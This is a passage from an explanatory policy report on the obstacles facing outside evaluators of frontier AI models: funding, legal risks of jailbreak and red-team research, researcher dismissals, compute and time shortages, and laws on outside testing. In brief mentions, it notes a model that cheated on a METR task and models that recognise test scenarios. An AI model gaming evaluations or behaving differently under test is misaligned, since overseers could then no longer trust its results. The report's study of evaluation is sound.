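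Evaluators who know a developer's staff this well may find it hard to criticize the developer in a report. A shared outlook could also lead both to overlook the same risks. If both think the main danger is a model that plans in secret, neither may spend much time on other harms. METR has repeatedly criticized Anthropic's evidence, which counts against the worry that evaluators will hold back criticism, but not the worry that they will overlook the same risks as the developer.

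METR's defenders can reply that few people understand these systems well enough to test them, and most of those people have worked at a leading company or know someone who does. Barnes says METR has to hire people who might otherwise join the companies, because the companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train models. METR also publishes its policy on conflicts of interest. The shortage of expertise is a good reason to employ such people, but it doesn't make them impartial. Evaluators could pair these specialists with more recruits from fields such as accident investigation, who would be less likely to share all the specialists' assumptions.

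### Other ways to pay

Each of the main proposals removes a different kind of pressure:

| Proposal | What it would prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy on developers | Dependence on one company's fees | Developers might control the pool or leave it |
| Payment or discounts from insurers | Payment by someone who gains from a lenient report | Insurers care mostly about losses they would have to cover |
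| Public funds | Rewards or punishment by a company | Politicians can cut the money or choose the questions |
| Random assignment | A company picking a lenient evaluator | It needs several competent evaluators for each risk |
| Cooling-off periods | Evaluators pleasing a company in the hope of a job there | They exclude people with recent knowledge |

Koivula and Tlaie give the most detailed plan for a pooled fund. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a payment they estimate at $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators and rotate them after a set period so that none came to depend on one company. The Frontier Model Forum would provide the first money and bring together the founding members, which is awkward because the Forum's own members are the companies being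 tested.

The levy also looks small, and developers could probably afford a much higher rate. If Anthropic spends $1 billion over five years on its work with Accenture, that is $200 million a year, four times the largest contribution in the plan.

The idea of involving insurers comes partly from Germany, where a brewery's steam boiler exploded in 1865. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies. An insurer that pays for accidents wants an inspector who finds faults. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that AI insurers offer lower premiums to companies that undergo credible tests. They acknowledge that AI could cause much wider damage than a boiler, so the incentive will be weak unless the law makes developers liable for harm. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude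 AI risks, and to require developers that sell to the state to carry explicit cover.

Governments could also license evaluators. A bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 provides for "independent verification organizations", and California has passed two laws on them. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom proposed the idea, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that need revenue from big developers might "start rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing would let the government punish evaluators that do this. But companies that can choose and pay any licensed evaluator would still have a reason to look for the most lenient one.

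Random assignment would stop that if there were enough evaluators. METR, one of the best-known, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Each new evaluator would also have to learn the company's systems and earn its trust to handle confidential information, so a fund might assign evaluators for two or three years at a time.

Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. The length matters in AI because after two years away, a former employee would know little about how the company trains its current models, but after six months he might still have close friends there and shares he can't yet sell. Requiring him to give up the shares and stay out of reviews of his old team would probably do more good than a long cooling-off period.

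Changing who pays wouldn't be enough by itself, because a company can end an evaluator's access even if it doesn't pay the evaluator. A fund that paid evaluators would have much more effect if it could also choose them and the company had to give them access.

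## Contracts, legal threats and pressure on people who speak

A company can also cut off researchers who have no separate agreement with it. Anyone who opens an account accepts the company's terms of service, which usually forbid certain requests. A researcher who asks a chatbot how to make a bomb, to test whether it refuses, may break the same rule as someone who plans to build one.

### What the terms of service forbid

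*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several smaller developers prohibited many standard tests in early 2024. These included jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. OpenAI's terms have also barred customers from using a model's answers to develop competing models. That rule is aimed at rivals, but it could affect a university group that trains its own assistant on those answers.

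The usual penalty is losing the account. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whose accounts were suspended during public-interest research by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney, which suspended the most. Their co-author Reid Southen had helped show that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem", and Midjourney suspended him repeatedly without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, which can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars. Opening a new account is hard when a company also blocks the old credit card and email address. Midjourney warned in its terms that if anyone's copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

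A suspension can also stop a researcher's other projects that use the same model. According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers therefore choose milder attacks, test text instead of images, or share their findings only with people they know. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so it can't show how common the problem is. It also leaves out anyone who was too worried to start. The authors say that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly, so a researcher may well break them without being penalized, but can't rely on that when planning a thesis.

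### Computer-misuse and copyright law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or beyond what it allowed. A developer could argue that having an account doesn't authorise a customer to attack its model. In 2021 the US Supreme Court interpreted the act narrowly, but it didn't decide whether a written policy alone can make access unauthorised. The Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors shouldn't charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop companies from suing them.

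When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI tried to get the case dismissed partly by alleging that the newspaper's tests of its model, which produced the evidence, amounted to hacking.

Copyright law adds another risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for one covering "trustworthiness" research on AI, such as tests for biased or sexually explicit output. NTIA, which the office must consult, supported them. HPC and Joint Academic Researchers argued in their *Ex Parte Letter* (2024) that the many signatures on an open letter showed that the lack of clear protection was likely to deter research.

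The Copyright Office refused the proposed exemption for AI security research in October 2024. Shira Perlmutter, who headed the office, reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms and not from section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* adds that the office found too little evidence that the section had deterred anyone. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that an official told reporters the decision was not a judgement on the research itself.

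When it refused the exemption, the Copyright Office helped researchers by clarifying that common AI research techniques don't violate section 1201 by themselves, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*. A researcher who only types unusual prompts into a chatbot therefore probably faces little legal risk under that section. Perlmutter's reasoning seems right, because an exemption from copyright law wouldn't have restored suspended accounts.

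But in the same round, the office renewed its exemption for good-faith security research without opposition (Federal Register, 2024). Someone who breaks a digital lock to find a security hole therefore has clearer protection than someone who breaks one to find out whether a model discriminates. The next round is due in 2027.

### Safe harbours and flaw reports

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers close most of these gaps themselves by making two promises, which they call safe harbours.

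Under the legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its published rules. It treats their work as authorised under the hacking law, makes no claim under section 1201, and waives any of its terms that would forbid the research. In return, researchers test only the systems the company has listed, report flaws promptly, and usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days. If they come across someone's private data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies.

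The technical safe harbour, which protects the researcher's account, is harder to provide because the company's filters check only the prompts, and a criminal's prompts may look the same as a researcher's. A university or non-profit could approve researchers in advance and give them access through its own account, so the company could trace any misuse to that institution. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. Alternatively, the company could offer a transparent appeal and restore the account if the research was legitimate.

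One objection is that criminals will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal promise protects only people who can show afterwards that they followed the rules, so it gives criminals no more protection than before. This reply works for lawsuits but is weaker for account suspensions, because an appeal can't undo the harm if a model has already given someone useful instructions for a weapon. For the most dangerous subjects, advance approval is probably better, although a company might approve only universities it expects to be friendly.

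OpenAI adopted part of the proposal after reading an early draft, extending its existing promise to security researchers to cover academic research on model safety, though with some ambiguity about what counted. In March 2024, Anthropic's and Meta's promises covered only traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Both companies reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a researcher who embarrassed them couldn't be sure of protection.

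A company can waive its right to sue but can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, which matters for tests that might produce illegal images. A safe harbour also doesn't give anyone access to an unreleased model. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still recommending safe harbours to developers and governments. They want the protection to cover only evaluators who follow established best practice, and to be narrow enough that somebody remains liable if an evaluator causes harm.

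In 2025, Longpre and a larger group proposed a system for reporting flaws, modelled on how security researchers report bugs. The finder would fill in a standard report describing the flaw and how to reproduce it. Each developer would accept reports of any kind of flaw, including biased or dangerous answers, and protect people who followed its rules. A shared centre would pass the report to every company affected, because one jailbreak often works on several companies' models and telling only one company leaves the others exposed.

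### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

Social media researchers faced these problems earlier. New York University's Ad Observatory studied political advertising on Facebook with a browser extension that volunteers installed. The extension copied the adverts they saw and Facebook's explanation of why it had shown each one. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of the researchers who ran the project.

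Facebook said the extension broke its rules against automated data collection and gathered information about people who hadn't agreed to it. It also said it was acting in line with its privacy obligations under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose adverts and names were already public.

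The FTC rejected Facebook's use of the order within days. Samuel Levine, then acting head of its consumer protection bureau, wrote to the company that the order didn't prevent it from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook could still enforce its own terms but could no longer suggest that the FTC required it to.

AI developers could make a similar argument, sometimes with more justification. Chats like those behind Stanford's DelusionEval often mention relatives or colleagues who haven't consented to the research. A developer that blocked such a project for privacy reasons might have a point. Its argument would be more convincing if it also offered the researchers a safer way to do the same study.

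### OpenAI's subpoenas

A lawsuit can also burden critics who aren't being sued. In 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to several non-profit groups that had criticised its plan to change its corporate structure. It sent them as part of its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a rival.

One recipient was the campaign group Encode, which was then supporting SB 53, a California bill on AI safety. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy delivered the papers to his home, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Another recipient, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had asked for records of everyone his group had talked to about the restructuring, including journalists.

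Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group and whether it was coordinating with Musk. Calvin denied that Musk funded Encode. He said Encode had objected in writing to handing over documents about the bill and that OpenAI hadn't pursued the matter. California enacted SB 53 that September.

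OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about links to Musk, but it could have done so without demanding records of the groups' conversations with legislators. The two groups campaign and monitor companies, and neither was testing OpenAI's models. Still, a similar demand could seriously damage a small evaluator, which would have to pay lawyers and might have to hand over records identifying employees who had spoken to it in confidence.

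### The three dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The dispute began over the written reasoning of OpenAI's models. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI had redesigned its models so they could think longer between written steps. This seems to make them more capable, but may also make their reasoning harder to follow.

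Balesni proposed that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He says he shared the proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it and he removed company secrets. Korbak, OpenAI's contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, also talked to Greenblatt, who was working on the investigation.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. OpenAI dismissed all three a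 week later. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

The three say that OpenAI gave them different reasons:

| Employee | Reason the employee reports | Employee's answer | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job | Signal wasn't approved, but using it wasn't the only reason |
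| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked secrets | He never shared company secrets | He broke clear policies on sensitive information |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened the message by mistake and reported it | The access itself wasn't the problem |

OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company said its investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described in an open letter, but it didn't say what the breach was. Balesni says he believes they were dismissed for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term corporate interests.

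Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the investigators' evidence. OpenAI's position has some support, since the design of its models is among its most valuable secrets and disappearing messages prevent a company from checking what an employee sent. Korbak says such messages are standard security practice in Silicon Valley, but they also destroy evidence that might clear the employee. The three had publicly criticised the company or the pace of AI development while they worked there, as Mowshowitz records in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, and Korbak had even said he was happy that OpenAI allowed it. But the investigation concerned private contact with outsiders, which a company may tolerate less than public criticism.

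The effect on evaluators is the same whoever is right. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. He and Korbak are not neutral witnesses to the mood at OpenAI, but their account is plausible because employees who don't know which contact with outsiders led to a dismissal have good reason to avoid all such contact. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may talk to auditors. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo does contain such rules, but they are strict.

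The three wrote in their letter that they feared OpenAI might use their dismissals to justify ending its plans for outside auditors, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*. OpenAI did not do so. METR has since hired Greenblatt, but OpenAI still included METR among its four assessors in November. At the end of that month, thezvi reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions of the new assessments unacceptable.

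### Whistleblower laws

Since January 2026, SB 53, which Encode supported, has prohibited developers of the most capable models from retaliating against some employees who report dangers. It protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they reasonably believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or has violated SB 53. They can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

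Outside evaluators aren't on that list. An engineer who suspects that training has taught a model to hide its mistakes would have legal protection if he told the attorney general, but SB 53 wouldn't obviously protect him if he told Apollo. It also wouldn't obviously cover Korbak's and Balesni's conversations with Greenblatt, even if everything they say is accurate. Federal trade secret law similarly protects people who reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but it doesn't mention evaluators.

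The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who report a breach inside a company or to an authority, and people who disclose one publicly in limited circumstances, such as when an authority has failed to act. A private conversation with an evaluator probably doesn't qualify. But the directive allows an outside body to run a company's internal reporting channel. If a developer gave an evaluator that role, employees could report concerns to the evaluator with legal protection.

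## Shortages of computing power, time, staff and models

An evaluator with a good contract and full legal protection may still lack the resources to run a proper test. Evaluators facing shortages usually scale back the evaluation rather than abandon it. They run each task once instead of five times, leave out the slowest tests, or study an older model.

### Computing power

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that run AI models) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. That year companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models, and Epoch AI identified none from academia. The computing power used to train such models has been doubling about every five months, which would multiply it by about 4,000 in five years. Median research spending in American computing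 departments that grant doctorates rose by about 50% between 2020 and 2025, and chips are not getting cheaper nearly fast enough to make up the difference.

A researcher with four GPUs can still do some useful work. The retraining attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models needed only two, so many academics could repeat it. Training one of those models from scratch takes about 2.3 × 10²² operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Four chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second would need about five and a half months, and the experiment required several models. A typical group can therefore break an open model's safeguards but can't easily find out which part of the training caused a flaw.

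Public schemes ease the shortage of computing power somewhat. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing time, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version, but the centre is still working out how it will operate. An older NSF scheme, ACCESS, approves small allocations quickly and awards larger ones after competitive review. Its current funding ends in 2027. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on national resources between 2014 and 2023, so public schemes don't automatically reach the groups with the least computing power.

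Researchers can run open-weight models on publicly provided chips, but they have to pay developers to use closed ones. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) welcomes efforts by the NSF and the US Department of Energy to let researchers pay for this access through their grants. Universities also need staff to run the machines. One expert quoted in *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) said that GPU clusters "by themselves are not enough", and others described departments that relied on a single technician after companies hired the rest.

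### What a thorough evaluation costs

METR's test of whether agents can speed up the training of a small language model shows how much a demanding evaluation can cost. METR let each agent spend up to $10,000 per run on computing and operating costs, and valued skilled human work at $150 an hour, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

Suppose an evaluator sets five tasks of this kind and runs each five times, because one good result may be luck. The 25 runs cost up to $250,000, and three researchers working for four weeks (480 hours) add $72,000. The total of $322,000 is near the bottom of the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for their lowest level of audit. A limit of $3,000 per run, about what Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents for access to models, would reduce the total to $147,000. But the evaluator might then underestimate what an agent could do with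 more money.

Repeating test runs is worth the expense. In METR's test, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but careful checking showed the gains were random noise. An evaluator who had the resources for only one run might have published them as real progress.

The sum also assumes that the tasks already exist and that the evaluator knows how long people need for them. If a task takes a skilled person 40 hours, one attempt costs $6,000 at METR's rate. Having three people try each of 20 such tasks would cost $360,000, more than the evaluation itself. This expense is probably one reason evaluators have so few long tasks and so few people to compare the models with. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for basing its time horizons on an "exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". It also objects that the tasks are unrealistic, partly because a computer must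 be able to score them. Human graders could judge more open-ended work, but they would add to the cost.

As models improve, the tasks also become less useful for measuring them. METR wrote in a November 2026 update that capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). An evaluator may therefore have to pay for a new set of long tasks soon after finishing the last one.

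### Testing windows

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months for GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week for newer models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One tester quoted in the article called the change "reckless". When asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework.

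Published testing times show a less regular pattern. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, lists times from system cards and evaluators' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and a person spot-checked and corrected it. These are some of the entries, with a later one from METR added at the end:

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
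| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | About 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
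| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

The times don't shrink steadily, and they depend on the evaluator as well as the company. Many companies publish no figure, so the list may not be typical. But nearly all the times are shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes as appropriate for most serious risks. The only possible exception is GPT-5, which METR first got access to four weeks before release.

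*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that with more time, evaluators can design tests for a particular model, fix faults in them and run them again. A week is enough to run an existing set of questions, but not to build realistic new scenarios after discovering that the model recognises the old ones, or to recruit people for a comparison. The agents in the shadow evaluations needed six days to write one paper, so a week would allow a single attempt with almost no time for grading. A week would also be too short for a trial like the eight-week biology study.

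Apollo received a first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before release. According to the system card, which miclchen quotes, Apollo expected to need a lot of time to develop the necessary experiments and decided not to give a formal assessment. Declining was more honest than running the old tests and reporting a good result, but Anthropic released the model without Apollo's assessment.

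METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks and called its evaluation "preliminary". It studied how the model might speed up AI research and did not assess whether the model had dangerous tendencies. The summary stated these limits.

Longer testing windows cost developers money, because their staff have to supervise the evaluators and a release may have to wait. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators less access for a minor update and more for a large jump in ability. Evaluators can also work inside a company for long enough that release dates matter less. Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, which will provide the necessary tools and computing power, according to an announcement that thezvi quotes. This arrangement eases Apollo's shortages of time and computing power but makes it more dependent on OpenAI.

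### Staff

METR's chief executive, Elizabeth Barnes, had said that fundraising limited recruitment, but in the summer of 2026 she told Business Insider that the problem was a shortage of talent rather than money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR had about 35 employees and offered salaries of up to $503,000.

METR's salaries and funding support her claim. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, a job advertisement, offers a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, and more for exceptional people. The $71 million that donors had promised by August would pay 35 people $450,000 a year each for more than four years, if METR spent it on nothing else. METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI companies, but a non-profit can't offer shares that may multiply in value.

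Few university groups can make such offers, so the best-paid evaluators may attract people from academia as well as from the companies. That would help METR without increasing the number of people in the field. Brundage and colleagues suggest that small organisations subcontract to specialists or form consortia, which would let an academic virologist contribute to an audit without leaving the university.

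An evaluator with too few staff has to choose which claims to leave untested. METR has placed six people at Anthropic, equal to about a sixth of the staff it had in the summer, and also has two assessments to complete at OpenAI. The same people might be needed to investigate the next incident. More money alone won't quickly add qualified evaluators, because they need to understand how companies train their models, and much of that knowledge is secret.

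### Models that researchers cannot test

Until 2026 academics could usually test a leading model once it went on sale. But Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI restricted the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. METR and Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before its release, according to *METR*, a web page summarising the model's system card. The security company Irregular and the American and British government institutes tested the cyber abilities of GPT-5.5 for OpenAI. Most university groups have no such arrangement with developers.

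Researchers may be unable to test all of a model's abilities even when the model is publicly available. Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Claude Opus 5.5 to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). A university group that tested Opus 5.5's hacking ability through an ordinary account would therefore mostly measure Opus 4.8's. The group could check whether the rerouting worked, but not how dangerous Opus 5.5 would be if the rerouting failed.

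Anthropic also prevents newer API accounts from editing the earlier context of a conversation with Opus 5.5, to make it harder for rivals to copy the model. This probably rules out experiments in which a researcher changes what the model has already written and observes how it responds. Customers also can't switch off the model's reasoning, so they can't compare its behaviour with and without reasoning.

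Security is a strong reason for these limits. A model that can find and exploit weaknesses in software would be useful to criminals, and every additional account gives thieves another way to reach it. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to METR's account for public models and used up a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses. If the stolen key had given access to an unreleased model without safeguards, the thieves could have used that model too. A university department that shares its computers among students would probably be easier to steal from than METR.

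But the limits can be broader than security requires. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says that the company chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks while it works to reduce its classifiers' false alarms. With the earlier Opus 5, Anthropic let customers at every access level look for vulnerabilities in source code and blocked the search only in compiled programs, whose source code isn't visible. Narrower limits like this let academics test more without removing every restriction.

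Developers run programmes for researchers. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten access schemes that were open in September 2026, including OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program. Most offer credits or subscriptions, which make testing cheaper but don't necessarily give researchers access to restricted models. Anthropic's verification programmes come closer to providing that access. Biology organisations can apply to have their legitimate work exempted from some safeguards, and the company plans to give more verified security professionals broader access to Opus 5.5. It is less clear whether an academic who wants to publish a critical test would qualify.

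An award may also go unused. Lavinda received 25 places on a Claude plan for scientists, but her university required staff to consult the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. She asked for permission, and 18 days later she had received only an automatic acknowledgement. A company would still count those 25 places as access it had provided. One case can't show how common this is.

### Letting AI do the evaluating

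AI systems could ease several of these shortages, since they can read thousands of transcripts overnight. Anthropic already uses an automated audit to test its models in thousands of simulated scenarios, although *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the company's alignment testing "still has limits". Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to automate their procedures wherever feasible. They also suggest using AI to analyse or summarise documents that a company considers too sensitive to show outsiders. That could give evaluators useful evidence, but they would have to trust a summary they couldn't check.

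The errors depend on the task. Lavinda had an AI-assisted process code the same documents twice, independently. The two passes agreed perfectly on simple facts, such as whether a scheme excluded certain kinds of institution. But one pass counted 54 eligibility conditions across the ten schemes and the other counted 37. On whether a researcher could use an award without further approval, their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.275, where 1 is perfect agreement. Lavinda published both results, but a single AI-assisted analysis would not have shown readers this disagreement.

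AI has done well in other cases. METR asked Opus 4.6 to estimate how much human work each improvement in its training test had taken, and interviewed two of the people who had done the most work. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, although METR considers the figure very uncertain. The AI agent that repeated Wan and colleagues' search found disclosures that people had missed, though it missed others. AI seems most useful as a second reader when a person can check what it finds.

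Relying on AI for judgement is riskier. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack found that their agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. An automatic scorer might also have counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success, which would have greatly inflated METR's estimate. When a model grades another model from the same company, both may share a blind spot that repeating the test won't reveal. Evaluators can reduce these errors by using models from different companies, planting known faults to see how many the AI finds, and having people check a random sample that includes transcripts the AI passed as harmless. These measures take staff time, so the savings are smaller than they first appear.

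### Flaws that are cheap to find

Shortages matter less if evaluators can find many of the important flaws with few resources, and some of the best findings were made that way. *Gender Shades* needed little more than photographs and access to three products, and METR uncovered the problem in Anthropic's training by asking a follow-up question.

*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined 13,921 papers from leading conferences on language processing and did not find that more computing power guaranteed more influence. However, only 38.5% of the papers gave both the type and number of GPUs, and the study measured the papers' influence rather than the soundness of safety tests.

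Criticizing a safety claim takes fewer resources than supporting one, because one documented failure can be enough. To support a claim that a model can't help build a weapon, an evaluator needs skilled staff, a version of the model without safeguards, enough computing power to get its best performance, and time to try again when the first method fails. Universities can do much of the work of finding failures with four GPUs and a modest API budget. Companies most want outsiders to support their safety claims, but the companies control the models and the time needed for that work.

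## What makes developers admit evaluators and act on findings

Evaluators depend on whatever makes a company cooperate. A law or a public promise may oblige the company to give them access, but it needs some other reason to act on what they find. In late 2026, most of the rules dealt only with access.

### Duties to let evaluators in

These are some of the main rules on outside testing, plus a bill before the US Congress. A dash marks a term that is open or unclear.

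| Rule | What a developer has to do | Start | Who counts as an evaluator | What becomes public | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Have outsiders evaluate each serious risk, with two exceptions | AI Act duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | Someone with expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and adequate security | Summaries where they help to manage the risk; the EU's AI Office gets the full reports | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
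| California SB 53 | Say how it uses outside assessors | January 2026 | — | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Say how it uses outside assessors | January 2027 | — | A safety framework | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord | Work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Signed September 2026 | Anyone "independent" and "external" | — | None |
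| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Submit to review by independent verification organisations | Not yet law | Organisations with a government licence | Information about the models | — |

The EU code comes closest to requiring outside tests, but signing is voluntary. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and signing the code is one way to show that they do. Meta refused to sign in 2025, so it has to show this another way.

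A signatory can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the whole process. The developer judges this itself, although it is a safety claim that outsiders would want to test. The second is when the developer looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint one. Developers may be able to use this second exception often because evaluators are so scarce, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

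The code also covers the period after release. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their models, including versions with few safeguards, and not to retaliate against people who test the models in good faith and publish the results. This is probably the most useful part for university groups, because they don't have to finish testing before a launch date.

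California and New York require much less. A company could comply with this part of SB 53 by stating truthfully that no outsider helped assess its model.

Two other California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern certifiers and auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 let developers volunteer for certification by state-approved private bodies in exchange for some protection in lawsuits over injury or damage. AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out audits. In those versions, neither bill required developers to hire a certifier or auditor.

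The Accord is nonbinding, which makes it the weakest rule on paper, but it has already had some effect. OpenAI cited it when announcing its agreements with four assessors, and ITPro took this as an admission that political pressure had forced the company to act. The pressure came from the attack on Hugging Face. If the public loses interest, OpenAI could let the agreements lapse without breaking any law.

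### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill, H.R. 9925, would make outside review a legal duty. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Larger developers would have heavier duties, including independent audits, plans for managing severe risks and reports of safety incidents.

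The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December, perhaps as part of a larger package (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In mid-November, Reuters still described a bill requiring independent security audits as a proposal by some legislators (*California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, 2026).

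Large developers and safety advocates both support outside auditing, according to Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman whose district covers much of Silicon Valley. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive has endorsed the plan. Developers have a practical reason to support it, because it would give them one national set of rules. The office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic cosponsor, says that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal. States could then no longer demand more than Congress does.

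The bill would license competing verification organisations and let them choose and improve their own methods. The government could revoke the licence of any organisation whose work proved unreliable. Fathom (2026), the non-profit behind the idea, praised the bill but asked that the government also be able to make companies close gaps in their safeguards early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Without that power, a verifier could report a serious gap a year before it caused any harm, and the developer might be free to leave it open.

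### Who will do the work

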